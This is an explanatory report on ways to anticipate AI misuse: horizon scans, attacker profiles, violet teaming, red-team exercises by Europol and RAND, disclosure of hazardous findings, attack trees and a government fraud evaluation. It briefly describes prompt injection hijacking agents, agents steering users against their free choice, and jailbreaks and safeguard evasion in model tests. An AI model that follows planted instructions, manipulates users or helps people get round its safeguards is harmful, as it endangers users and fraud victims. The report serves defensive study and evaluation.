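- **Consent:** An agent booking a table may give the user's address to one restaurant, fail to get a booking and move on to another. The first restaurant still has the address.
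- **Oversight and vulnerability:** People who come to rely on an agent tell it more and become easier to influence.
- **Failure and recovery:** One agent's mistake can spread to others. Certifying an agent once is not enough, because its tools and behaviour may change afterwards.

Most of these are not misuse, because they can happen without anyone intending harm. The clearest misuse in the Valencia results is people using their own agents to manipulate others. Outsiders can also take control of someone else's agent, for instance through *prompt injection*, where they plant instructions in material the agent will read. This is also deliberate harm, but different people can prevent it. The owner of a hijacked agent can limit what it is allowed to do, but an attacker who owns the agent doesn't want to limit it, so the developer or the intended victims have to restrain it.

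Jenkins and colleagues also include agents that steer users in ways that undermine free choice, which is a malfunction if nobody intended it. They add advertisers, platforms and developers that shape an agent's behaviour through default settings or commercial incentives. Much of this may be legal, so whether it counts as misuse is partly a political question.

A privacy failure can become the first step of a misuse. In one example, an assistant that schedules pet care holds information that shows when a home is empty. The assistant may leak this information by accident, but a scammer who uses it to choose a victim is committing a misuse. A workshop that recorded only the leak would miss most of the misuse pathway.

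The Valencia groups may have found so little misuse because their first question was about future uses. People who begin with a legitimate use tend to think of ways it could go wrong, and are less likely to think of a tool that only a criminal would want.

### Starting from a story

Organisers can also write examples of misuse themselves and ask experts to react to them. Houde, Liao and colleagues (2020) did this in *Business (mis)Use Cases of Generative AI* with three *design fictions*, short invented stories about how people might use a technology. They interviewed six software engineers from their own organisation, IBM Research, about the stories. In one, a website rewrites other people's books so that customers can sell them as their own. In another, an insurer refuses to pay for a woman's treatment because of a faked video of her smoking at a wedding. The third concerns a murder trial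 and a sound recording that might be fake.

Each story opened in 2020. The engineers read the opening, invented a worst case for 2030, and then read the researchers' version of 2030. They were then asked seven questions, including whether the scenario was plausible, how it could be worse and who could improve it. Each story took about 15 minutes.

A story like this includes a motive and a victim, which a one-line entry in a list may not. It can also suggest an unexpected attacker. Someone asked to list AI-enabled frauds will probably think of people cheating insurers before an insurer cheating its customers. One engineer thought that models posing as people in live conversation could be especially harmful, and compared this to the existing scam in which someone pretends to be a relative who needs money to get out of trouble abroad. This is close to the voice-cloning fraud that banks now deal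 with.

But the engineers were divided over whether such futures were inevitable or unlikely, and Houde and colleagues did not try to settle this by scoring. The engineers' comments were fairly general, though more nuanced about technical defences than about law and regulation, as one would expect from software engineers. They reacted in detail to three misuses that the researchers had already thought of, whereas Kemp and colleagues began with 83 suggestions from their participants.

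### Who is missing, and what the briefing does

Every list depends on who was asked. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that most of their participants came from developed economies and that industry, policymakers and communities were under-represented. The workshop was less balanced than the original panel because the participants from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia could not attend. The agentic AI scan has 25 authors, of whom one works at IBM, one at the Dutch data protection authority, and the rest at universities or research institutes. None lists a police force or a bank as an affiliation. Houde and colleagues' six engineers all came from one employer, and the researchers recommended more diverse participants in future.

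Asking people for ideas is easier than getting them into one room. The 2014 conservation scan had 20 core participants, but at least 369 people contributed to the suggestions. For *Horizon scanning for European wild pollinators*, 18 experts asked colleagues inside and outside their field and searched social media, blogs, podcasts and the news. A misuse scan could collect suggestions from bank helpline staff or people who support fraud victims, without asking them to spend a day at the workshop.

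The briefing can also narrow the search, and the study by Houde and colleagues offers slight evidence of this. While discussing their own versions of 2030, the engineers suggested that machine-written text might be better than human writing for some purposes. After they read the researchers' version, in which copied books had flooded the market, they worried about a descent into mediocrity. The study had only six participants and a fixed order of discussion, so it can't show that the story changed their minds, but that possibility is a good reason to collect participants' own ideas first. Kemp and colleagues did so, although they had already told participants what kind of issue to submit.

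An organisation that runs a scan also influences it through its choice of categories. Tucker (2025), in *WHO and artificial intelligence*, analysed eight foresight documents that the World Health Organization published between 2021 and 2024. He found that they focused on particular medical uses of AI, mostly treated AI separately from other technologies, and never mentioned the possibility of general-purpose AI. He counted one reference to a specific AI application in the scan of dual-use concerns. Tucker argues that WHO used the exercises to support its existing policies and drew on the experts for legitimacy. His evidence for this argument is weaker, because he had only the published documents and could not see which of the experts' ideas had been dropped.

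Hulme criticises horizon scans in his own field because most of their "emerging" issues are already well known to researchers. He partly blames academic publishing, which demands evidence that a really new issue won't yet have. The same criticism applies to the bioengineering scan, where an average of 69% of participants had already heard of each issue on the final list. Hulme recommends agreeing beforehand on how much evidence makes an issue too familiar to include. He also suggests that the group first map the relevant political, economic, social and technical forces, so that participants think beyond their own specialisms. However, this map can steer participants' thinking, as other briefings can.

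Another of his remedies is to ask everyone for at least one "wild card", an event that seems very unlikely but would matter greatly. An earlier scan of biological invasions that he discusses anticipated neither a global pandemic nor the rise of AI. He also suggests adding automated searches, which may reduce personal bias. According to *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa*, however, these searches need well-chosen keywords, and people can spot issues that have no established keywords yet or have not appeared online. For example, investigators may well know about a new fraud for some time before anyone names it.

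Opening a misuse scan to hundreds of contributors carries a risk that conservationists don't usually face. A public call for new ways to commit crimes with AI could create an information hazard by giving criminals ideas. Organisers can reduce this risk by asking outsiders what misuse they have seen and whom it hurt, and asking only a smaller group how it was done.

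## What happens when experts take the attacker's side?

A horizon scan gives organisers a list of possible misuses, but they can't tell from the list whether an attacker would bother with any of them. Organisers can learn more by giving experts an attacker's aim and budget and asking for a plan. The experts may plan on paper, sometimes for a technology that nobody has built yet, or they may test how much a working model helps them.

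### Choosing the attacker

The organisers first write a *threat actor profile*, which describes the aim, skill, money, time and access of the attacker the players will portray. Without one, a group can argue for an hour about whether a plan would work, simply because one member is picturing a lone student and another a foreign intelligence service.

AI developers are often vague about the attacker too. Zhang collected every description of an attacker involving cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from twelve developers' safety policies as of April 2026. The start-up Magic gave the most specific description, a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million worth of computing power. Other developers mention "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" attackers without explaining the terms, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe an attacker.

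Zhang proposes describing every attacker by the same six attributes, each with four or five tiers. The table gives the range of each attribute and the tiers for two invented attackers.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Radicalised graduate researcher | Criminal group of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Types requests into existing products | Makes breakthroughs | Runs own models | Builds tools around models |
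| Knowledge of the field | None | Mastery | Some specific expertise | Knows the concepts |
| Organisation | One person or a tiny cluster | Institution of 100 or more | Alone | Small group, informal leader |
| Facilities | Publicly available resources | Large permanent facilities | Shared university laboratory | Own purpose-built infrastructure |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
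| Time | Under a day | Over six months | One to six months | One day to a week |

Both attackers could count as "moderately capable", but a model would help them in different ways. The researcher already knows the biology, so help with planning matters more than answers to textbook questions. The criminals know little about their target, and a model might save them a lot of work learning about it. An organiser who has filled in the profile can choose players and tasks to match it.

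Organisers can also use the money tiers as a rough check on realism. Zhang draws on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Players with a $10 million budget are therefore playing a very unusual attacker, though this may still be worth doing if the organisers are mainly worried about a rare catastrophe.

The scheme is harder to apply than it looks, and Zhang misplaces two of his own examples. The description of the researcher mentions little experience beyond consumer chatbots, yet the assigned tier is for someone who runs their own models. The criminals rent their infrastructure, but their tier is for attackers who control their own. Two organisers may well score the same attacker differently, and Zhang reports no test of whether they would agree.

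The six attributes also leave out what the attacker wants, which a role-play needs. Someone who wants money will drop a plan that costs more than it brings in, while someone who wants revenge may carry on. A usable profile therefore needs an aim and a definition of success. The players should also know what else the attacker could do with the same money, so that they have something to compare the AI model with.

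Organisers should fix the attacker's profile before the exercise starts. Otherwise they can explain any surprising result by deciding afterwards that the attacker was cleverer or poorer than they had first assumed. Zhang compares a profile fixed in advance to the analysis plans that medical researchers write before a trial. A fixed profile also lets organisers change one attribute at a time, for example by giving a second group the same attacker with an extra month.

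### The violet-teaming pilot

*Violet teaming* is an exercise that examines a technology's benefits, misuse and safeguards together, including the institutions around it. Titus and Russell proposed it in 2023 as an extension of red teaming and of blue teaming, in which people look for defences. Batalis and colleagues believe their pilot workshop was the first attempt to put it into practice.

Its subject was biosurveillance, the continuous monitoring of people and places for signs of disease. Participants considered systems that look for anything that might cause disease instead of testing for a fixed list of known germs, and how AI could improve them. The organisers divided the participants into groups of four or five. As far as they could, they gave each group a biosurveillance researcher, a technical specialist, someone with experience of running or advising government programmes, and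 a security expert. Each group followed the same hypothetical AI capability through three sessions, with about an hour's discussion in each:

- **Benefits:** The players were an advisory committee to the US Department of Defense, choosing which AI capabilities deserved investment.
- **Misuse:** They became a well-resourced group that wanted to cause harm with a biological agent. They had to decide whether to acquire the capability from the first session, and to name specific ways in which it would improve their plan.
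- **Introduction:** They became government staff who had to put the capability to use, deal with the weaknesses they had just found, and identify obstacles such as missing funds or legal powers.

At the time, much of the public debate was about AI tools that could help design more dangerous germs. The groups playing attackers found that simpler means would serve that purpose better than such tools. The surveillance system looked like a better target. An attacker might feed it corrupted data or break into it to set off false alarms, to distract officials from a real attack or to make them stop trusting the system.

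The second session probably produced this result because the players had to decide whether the capability was worth acquiring. Almost anything could be misused, so a group asked only for possible misuses has no reason to reject weak ideas. People spending an imaginary budget soon start comparing the capability with other things they could buy.

In one group's scenario, an intruder made the system display a false laboratory result. Better computer security would make this less likely but could not rule it out, so the group proposed that staff telephone the laboratory to confirm any result with serious consequences. Because this check happens outside the software, it works even after a break-in. It would work less well against a flood of false alarms, since staff can make only so many calls.

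The mix of people also helped in the third session. One proposal looked promising until the policy experts explained that it needed powers the agency in the scenario did not have, and the group revised it.

The organisers described all three sessions at the start. Batalis and colleagues think participants spoke more frankly about misuse because they knew they would get a chance to fix the problems. This seems likely, especially for people who develop such tools. But a workshop that ends with a session on introducing the technology can hardly conclude that nobody should build it. The organisers seem to accept this, since they recommend the format for technologies that people badly need or will deploy whatever the risks.

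The players knew that the attacker they were playing was well-resourced and wanted to use a biological agent, but some other details were left open, and groups sometimes spent time debating what to focus on. The organisers say the most valuable ideas also came out of these open discussions, so they suggest a loose scenario for collecting ideas and a tight one for comparing groups.

All of this evidence comes from the organisers' observations of a single pilot workshop. No comparison group discussed the same capability in an ordinary meeting, so the useful ideas may have come more from the choice of people, or from several hours of attention, than from the violet format. Batalis and colleagues don't report how many people took part or how many groups reached each finding. They call some of the insights "non-obvious", though a computer security specialist might have thought of false alarms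 fairly quickly. The result about weapon design applies only to the capability these groups imagined, and other biological AI tools could be more useful to an attacker.

### Europol tries out ChatGPT

In a paper exercise, players have to guess how well a model would answer them, and a whole plan can depend on a wrong guess. When they use a live model, they see its refusals and mistakes and find out how long it takes to check its answers.

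An early example is Europol's *ChatGPT* (2023), which reports on workshops the EU's police agency held within months of the chatbot's release. The participants came from across the agency and included specialists in organised crime, cybercrime, counterterrorism and information technology. They tested criminal uses on the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT and also considered how it might help investigators.

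The specialists concluded that ChatGPT could help with fraud, propaganda and basic hacking tools, and that users could get past many of its safeguards fairly easily. For example, bad spelling had often exposed phishing messages, but a fraudster with poor English could now write like a real company. The specialists also thought that a beginner could learn about an unfamiliar type of crime much faster. All the information ChatGPT gave them was already on the internet, but it could arrange the information into steps and answer follow-up questions.

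OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and claimed that it was less likely to answer harmful requests. Europol retried the workshop's criminal uses on it, found that all of them still worked, and got more advanced answers in some cases. This quick check may be the most useful part of the exercise, because experts' time is expensive but others can reuse their cases to test the next model.

Europol's experts had no comparison group either. A detective who gets a good phishing email in two minutes has shown that the model can write one, but not how many more victims would pay or how long a fraudster would have taken without the model. The claim that ChatGPT makes crime "significantly easier" is therefore an expert judgement about uplift, not a measurement. The public report also omits the number of participants and how often their attempts failed.

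### RAND compares teams with and without a model

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise that did have a comparison group. RAND, an American research institute, ran it with the language models of summer 2023. In the main comparison, twelve teams of three played attackers planning a biological attack. Each team was supposed to include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone with language model experience.

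The attackers in the four scenarios were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company. Each scenario specified the attacker's strategic aim, the location, the targeted population and the available resources. For each scenario, one team could use only the internet, and two teams could also use one of two unnamed language models. The researchers assigned the teams at random. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan.

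Eight specialists then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Four of the specialists rated biological feasibility and the other four rated operational feasibility. They used a version of the Delphi method without the usual anonymity. After giving first scores on their own, they met for two days. For each plan, the person with the lowest score explained their reasoning first, then the person with the highest, and then the others added anything missing. Everyone then submitted a final score.

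An attack needs both the biology and the operation to work, so Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores (B and O) with a geometric mean:

V = √(B × O)

One team scored 4.50 for its operation but only 1.25 for its biology, for a combined score of 2.37. An ordinary average would have been 2.88, which would have given the team more credit for a plan that was strong in only one part.

Plans from the eight teams with a model scored 3.30 on average, and plans from the four teams without one scored 3.52. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and no plan came close to a 7, the lowest score that counts as "satisfactory". Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not usefully help plan such an attack.

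With so few teams, the comparison was not very sensitive. The published scores imply a 95% interval for the effect of using a model that runs from roughly 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better, so a very large benefit is unlikely but a moderate one remains possible. Walsh (2024) argued that two early experiments, including RAND's, had too many limitations to be definitive and should mainly help researchers design better ones.

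The teams reported that one of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its users often went back to ordinary web searches. The other model answered more freely, and one team said it had got the information it needed. That team's plan received the lowest score of the twelve. This mismatch is a problem for anyone who judges a model by asking red teamers how helpful it was.

Three extra teams tested different backgrounds, all with access to a model. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and scored 1.25 and 2.12. The third was very experienced with language models but had no background in biology or operations. It scored 5.24, the highest of all fifteen teams, which the researchers attribute mainly to careful reading of the scientific literature. But this team finished late, so only four specialists scored its plan, without the joint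 meeting that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put it behind the best ordinary team, which scored 5.11.

Mouton and colleagues think that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model. The extra teams are weak evidence for this, but the scores of the twelve main teams also support it. They ranged from 1.98 to 5.11, although some of that spread must come from differences in scenario difficulty. One team without a model spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario, which probably lost it points.

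The researchers also point out that real biological attacks are very rare, citing a database in which 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years used a biological weapon. They give this share as 0.0001%, but it is closer to 0.02%. Their exercise went only as far as a written plan, whereas the later trial by Hong and colleagues tested novices in the laboratory.

RAND's result is now mostly of historical interest because the models have changed so much since 2023. The study's design is still useful because it gives experts a role and much freedom, as a workshop does, but also uses random assignment and independent scoring.

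### Expert red teaming in 2026

Developers now describe expert red teaming in *system cards*, the testing reports they publish with new models. The experts may test how well a model plans new experiments, tells good ideas from poor ones, or performs as a laboratory assistant. According to Zhang, the experts who tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 saw it as a "force multiplier" that could speed up research but not produce truly new insights. Those who tested Claude Mythos Preview, another 2026 Anthropic model, also found it useful for making research faster and broader.

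A force multiplier helps people who can already do some of the work, so these findings are mainly relevant to skilled attackers. They also don't measure how much a model would help. Anthropic acknowledged that, even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. It expected that clearly ruling this out might soon be difficult or impossible.

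The experts' task has changed. When models made elementary mistakes, a specialist could dismiss them after an afternoon of testing. Models now answer most questions competently, so the specialist has to judge how much a competent answer would help a particular attacker, and talking to the model is not a good way to find out.

Suppose a developer is worried that its model could help fraudsters pose as a bank. An experienced fraud investigator who spends a day probing the model can tell a convincing script from an amateurish one, and may discover a trick that nobody had thought to test. A successful attempt shows that the model can help with this kind of fraud, but a failed one is only weak evidence that the model is safe. Automated tests and uplift trials can supply some of the missing evidence.

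With an automated test, the developer can easily put the same several hundred requests to every new model and compare the success rates. But the test usually captures little of how a real fraudster would adapt over a long exchange.

Only an uplift trial, such as the one by Hong and colleagues, measures uplift directly, by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. Such trials are slow and expensive, so a developer can run them for only a few misuses. The results also depend heavily on the participants, the time they get and the task, so a trial with students doesn't reveal much about professional fraudsters.

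It therefore makes sense for experts to probe first, for developers to turn the experts' findings into automated tests, and for researchers to save the trials for misuses where the size of the uplift would change a decision. None of these methods can prove that a model is safe. Zhang reports that David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, made the same point about existing tests to a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026, though he said they can show that a system is dangerous.

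### When an exercise produces something dangerous

An expert who succeeds in the attacker's role has found something a real attacker might want. The best-known example involves a specialised drug-discovery tool, not a general-purpose model. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, had software that proposed new molecules and normally avoided toxic ones. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, invited the company to give a conference talk on how AI for drug discovery might be misused.

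*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins, describes what happened when the company's researchers set their software to look for toxic molecules while preparing the talk. The researchers had spent years using computers to improve health and admitted that they had never seriously considered using them to cause harm. In less than six hours, the software proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, including known chemical weapons and many new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic.

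The researchers only predicted that the new molecules would be toxic and did not make any of them. They also did not examine how anyone could make them, which would be a serious obstacle for most attackers. But Urbina and his co-authors had shown that one step in a misuse pathway was much easier than they had assumed. They already had the tool, and a conference invitation was enough to prompt the discovery.

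The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term *information hazard*, distinguished several kinds in a 2011 paper, three of which apply here. A *data hazard* comes from specific facts, such as a formula. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. An *attention hazard* comes from pointing people towards something that was already public but easy to overlook. The researchers did not publish the list of molecules, which would have been a data hazard. They did publish the idea, and the press coverage drew attention to it. They wrote that they could erase the molecules, but not the knowledge of how to recreate them.

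### Publish or restrict?

The main argument for publishing is that defenders can't protect themselves against a misuse they haven't heard of. The drug-discovery researchers were experts in their own tool and had still overlooked how it could be misused, so colleagues elsewhere probably had too. Publication also lets other people find mistakes. Zhang notes that when developers keep their test methods secret, they may reduce information hazards, but they make it hard for outsiders to check the tests' quality or compare results. Some findings are also reassuring, like the violet-teaming groups' conclusion that a feared misuse was impractical. If organisers withheld those findings, defenders might go on preparing for the wrong attack.

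One reason to restrict findings is that publication cannot be undone. A few dozen people at a developer or a bank may be able to act on a detailed finding, but anyone can read a public report. Attackers can also learn where to look from the findings that worry experts.

Experts in a workshop may pick the few relevant facts out of thousands and put them in order, which could help an attacker even if those facts are already online. This weakens the common defence that the information is already public. Europol's specialists were worried about ChatGPT because it could select and organise facts in this way, although all the information it gave them was publicly available.

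Urbina and his co-authors were probably right to publish, because their warning worked without the dangerous details. Drug companies didn't need to see the molecules to understand that they had to control access to such tools. The decision to publish is harder when defenders need the details to act on a warning.

In late 2011, an American advisory board asked two scientific journals to leave the methods out of papers on bird flu, intending that only people who needed the full versions would get them. But officials struggled to find a workable way to do this, and in 2012 the board recommended publishing revised papers in full, partly because of new information about the risks and benefits. Organisers of a misuse workshop can avoid some of this difficulty by deciding before the workshop who will receive the detailed findings.

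Computer security researchers often delay publication instead. They report a flaw to the company responsible and wait a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before publishing it, so that the company has time to repair it. This can work for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but it works badly for an open-weight model because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

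### Reports in tiers

In *tiered reporting*, organisations write different versions of their findings for different readers. Europol published a 14-page report on its ChatGPT workshops and produced a longer version for law enforcement only. The lawyer Riehle summarised the findings for a legal journal in *The Impact of ChatGPT on Law Enforcement*. She could tell her readers that the longer version existed but could not describe its contents.

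Governments also received a summary, the Council of the European Union's *Artificial intelligence from a law enforcement perspective* (2023), which went to national delegations six weeks after the public report. It covers two things the public version doesn't spell out: the online grooming of children and some uses for investigators, such as help with unfamiliar types of crime. It also includes a question about whether the delegations need a common approach to criminal abuse of general-purpose AI, which ministries can answer without knowing how any particular fraud works.

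Organisers could split a finding, such as the false-alarm attack from the violet-teaming pilot, between a public report and a restricted version. The public report can explain that attackers may try to discredit a disease surveillance system, and recommend confirming serious results by telephone. The people who run the system also need to know which records and connections an intruder could reach, so those details belong in the restricted version. Neither version should contain working instructions for the attack, because nobody needs them.

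Restricted versions can leak, and even if they don't, outsiders have to trust the people who decide what to leave out. Small omissions can matter too. Mouton and colleagues call their two models only "LLM A" and "LLM B", so readers can't tell which developer's model refused most of the dangerous questions and which was easier to persuade.

Zhang suggests a public register that would list each evaluation's attacker profile and results, with dangerous details removed. Readers could see, for instance, that a developer had tested its model with novices but never with trained biologists, without seeing the questions.

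## How is a misuse pathway broken into steps, and where can it be interrupted?

Experts who play the attacker usually produce a plan in ordinary prose, but defenders need to see which steps depend on one another and where the attacker has alternatives. Criminologists, network defenders and computer security specialists have each developed a way of recording this structure. Each method leaves something out, which matters when someone uses the result to decide where to intervene.

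### Crime scripts

The criminologist Derek Cornish proposed the *crime script* in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994). He borrowed the idea from the cognitive scientists Schank and Abelson, who thought people know how to behave in a restaurant because they have learned a script: enter, sit down, order, eat, pay, leave. A crime script likewise divides an offence into scenes and lists the people, equipment and places each scene needs.

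Cornish recommends starting from a general sequence that runs from preparation to the aftermath and exit, then filling it in for one specific offence. Any steps left blank are ones that nobody has investigated. Without such a framework, people tend to record what their job leads them to notice. He suggests that in professional car theft, for example, police focus more on how thieves disguise the cars, which helps detect the crime, than on information that might help prevent it. He also warns against making scripts too general, because stealing a car to race it involves different steps from stealing one for export, and a measure that stops one may not affect the other.

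A script is useful for recording the parts of a crime that lie outside the technology, such as the person who lends a fraudster a bank account. It can also show that different crimes rely on the same services, such as money laundering or forged documents, so one control could affect several crimes.

Offenders improvise, though a script can look like a fixed sequence. Cornish illustrates this with "ringing", in which thieves steal cars and disguise them for resale. He divides it into theft, concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal. If thieves have two ways of doing each, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible routes. Not all of them would work, and thieves settle on a few that do, but they can try others when the police close one. A script doesn't normally include each route's cost or success rate. Ekblom and Gill (2015), in *Rewriting the Script*, also found the concept's foundations unclear and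 too narrow for the ways researchers had come to use it.

### Kill chains

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, adapted a military idea, the *kill chain*, to computer intrusions. They worked at the American defence company Lockheed Martin and were mainly concerned with well-funded groups that spend years trying to steal secrets. They divided an intrusion into seven phases:

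1. **Reconnaissance:** choosing and researching the target.
2. **Weaponisation:** packaging malicious code in something that can be delivered, such as a document.
3. **Delivery:** getting the package to the target.
4. **Exploitation:** getting the code to run.
5. **Installation:** securing a lasting foothold.
6. **Command and control:** communicating with the compromised computer.
7. **Actions on objectives:** doing what the intruder came for, typically stealing data.

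Defenders then list what they could do in each phase to detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive or destroy the attack. A software patch, for example, denies exploitation. The empty cells in the resulting grid show where they have no defence.

Hutchins and his co-authors argue that an intruder has to get through every phase, so one working defence is enough to stop the intrusion. This is true of a single attempt, but intruders come back. In their example, defenders block an attack in December, and by March the intruder has changed the packaging and delivery. The defences in those phases no longer work, but one elsewhere in the chain does because the intruder has reused something the defenders had already seen. Hutchins and his co-authors think intruders have to reuse tools to keep their costs down. AI could weaken this argument if it makes new code and messages cheap enough for intruders to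 change everything each time.

The seven phases fit intrusions that use malicious software, but they fit telephone fraud poorly, because a caller who talks an employee into making a payment doesn't install anything. The chain also doesn't show alternative routes, such as bribing an employee for a password, which lets an intruder skip several phases. Analysts who need more detail can use MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques on which some numerical risk models are based.

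### Attack trees

An *attack tree*, as described in *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999), puts the attacker's goal at the top and the alternative ways of achieving it underneath. The attacker needs only one of the branches under an OR node, but all of the branches under an AND node. To open a safe, for example, a thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open or arrange for it to be badly installed. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, the thief must both listen to the owner and get the owner to say it.

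If analysts estimate what each basic step costs, they can work out the cost of the whole attack:

- cost of an OR node = cost of its cheapest branch
- cost of an AND node = sum of the costs of its branches

In one of Schneier's examples, the cheapest way to open a safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, which costs $20,000. If the owner raises that person's pay enough that a bribe would cost $80,000, the cheapest attack is to threaten them instead, which costs $60,000. The raise therefore adds only $40,000 to the cost of opening the safe, even though it adds $60,000 to the cost of a bribe.

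The calculation also depends on who is attacking. Bored students will probably not bribe anyone, but organised criminals may, so a tree needs a threat actor profile.

A tree usually doesn't show the order in which things happen, how long they take or what a defender would notice at the time. It can also lack a branch that nobody thought of. Schneier recommends giving the tree to other people to extend, over several months if necessary, and a workshop is a quick way to do some of this.

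Trees also limit who needs to see dangerous details, because someone who uses a branch in a larger tree needs only the value at its top. A workshop can use a biologist's estimate of how hard a step is without learning how to do the step, although the group then has to trust the estimate.

### Which steps does AI make easier?

A map of steps is more useful if it also records which steps take attackers the most resources, because help from AI would save them the most there. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) studies these *bottlenecks* in cyberattacks. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, examined over 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven representative types of attack, including phishing and malware. They identified likely bottlenecks from incident records, then checked them with ten offensive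 security experts from Google.

The experts considered thirteen major cyberattacks since 2010, such as WannaCry and SolarWinds. For each phase of an attack, they estimated the working days and money that a Google security specialist of median skill would need to repeat it without AI. They gave ranges and said how confident they were. Each expert assessed two attacks, with seven attacks assessed by two experts and six by one. The experts then saw a colleague's reasoning or received anonymous comments. The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 and counted any phase that made up at least 10% of the total as a bottleneck.

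| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

The shares add up to about 100%, so they are presumably averages over all thirteen attacks. If they are right, a model that halved the cost of weaponisation would save the attacker about 18% of the total cost on average, while one that made installation free would save only 3%.

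I wouldn't lean on the exact figures, a cautious reader might say, and the averages do move easily.

Without SolarWinds, the share for actions on objectives falls from 18% to 11%. The 10% threshold is also low, since seven equal phases would take 14% each and all count as bottlenecks. The thirteen attacks are famous, so the list leaves out attackers who gave up because a step was too expensive.

A bottleneck for the attacker isn't necessarily a good control point. Attackers do most of their weaponisation on their own computers, where the victim can't interfere, though an AI developer might refuse to help. Delivering an email takes the attacker very little effort, but an email provider can block it.

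Rodriguez and colleagues also tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges chosen to match the bottlenecks, and it solved 11. Its success rate was 40% on challenges about avoiding detection but only about 6% on exploiting software flaws, the skill that tests most often measure. They concluded that AI mainly made attackers faster and let them attack more targets. The model is now far out of date, so its score is weak evidence of current risk, but the method is still useful. The researchers compare it to measuring inflation, where statisticians repeatedly price the same basket of goods.

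The UK's AI Security Institute built a test of AI models around the steps of a fraud. Its *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (February 2026) divides the crime into six stages: planning, gathering intelligence, falsification, engaging the victim, evading detection and scaling up. The researchers based the stages on British fraud law and past incidents. They then marked where a model might help, such as by collecting information about a target or inventing a false identity, and asked law-enforcement and policy experts whether this matched their experience.

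The experts reviewed the later drafts, supplied examples for the scoring levels, and scored sample answers. The researchers could then compare the automatic scoring with the experts' scores.

The test covers romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. Each crime has three types of attacker: a person with few technical skills, a person with programming or security knowledge, and an organised group. For each of the nine combinations, the researchers wrote a conversation of twelve prompts, with an opening request and a follow-up for each stage. They wrote each conversation twice, once with an openly criminal purpose and once with an innocent pretext, for a total of 216 prompts. They also tried two kinds of *jailbreak*, general instructions meant to stop a model from refusing. They tested fourteen models in 20,088 different configurations, running each five times.

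Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 6 on two scales. *Actionability* measures whether the answer contains material a criminal could use, and *information access* measures how far it goes beyond what a web search would provide. A refusal scores 1 on both. A 2 means generic information or the equivalent of basic search results, and a 4 means ready-to-use material or detailed guidance.

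Most answers were of little use to a criminal. On actionability, 88.5% scored 1 or 2, and 5.6% scored 4 or more. On information access, 67.5% scored 1 or 2, and 7.5% scored 4 or more. An innocent pretext raised the average score by 0.86 points for actionability and 1.20 for information access. The jailbreaks made no clear difference, and the type of attacker made very little difference.

The choice of model mattered much more. Two of the fourteen were "uncensored" open-weight models, retrained not to refuse requests, and 22.5% of their answers scored 4 or more on actionability. With innocent pretexts, an uncensored version of the small model Llama 3.1 8B had the highest predicted actionability score, 3.26. But Mistral Medium, which was not one of the uncensored models, had the highest score for information access, 3.11 compared with 2.85 for the Llama model.

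The researchers conclude that the models provide "relatively minimal uplift" unless users make an extensive effort to get around the safeguards, but the test can't establish this. Nobody attempted the same tasks with a search engine alone, so the comparison with a web search rests on the experts' intuition. A low score can also mean that a model was unable to help or that it refused, and only inability would still protect victims if someone removed the safeguards. The prompts were fixed in advance, whereas a fraudster would adapt to each answer. The test also covered only text, not cloned voices or fake video.

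The published results are also less useful for choosing control points than the design suggests. They compare models, crimes and pretexts, but not the six stages, so a reader can't see which stage of a fraud the models help with most. The victim's payment comes at the end of the engagement stage and isn't a separate stage, although the payment may be the best place to stop the crime.

### A fraud with four routes

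Suppose a fraudster wants to pose as a company's finance director and persuade an accounts clerk to make a payment. The fraudster can prepare the deception with a hosted model, which runs on its developer's servers, or with an open-weight model on a private computer. The approach to the clerk can be by telephone or email. Whatever the fraudster chooses, the clerk has to make a bank transfer. As an attack tree, the fraud requires:

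(hosted model OR open-weight model) AND (telephone OR email) AND bank transfer

This gives 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 routes. If the developer of the hosted model bans the fraudster, the two routes through the open-weight model remain. If the telephone company also blocks the calls, the fraudster can still use the open-weight model and email. But if the bank stops the transfer, all four routes fail.

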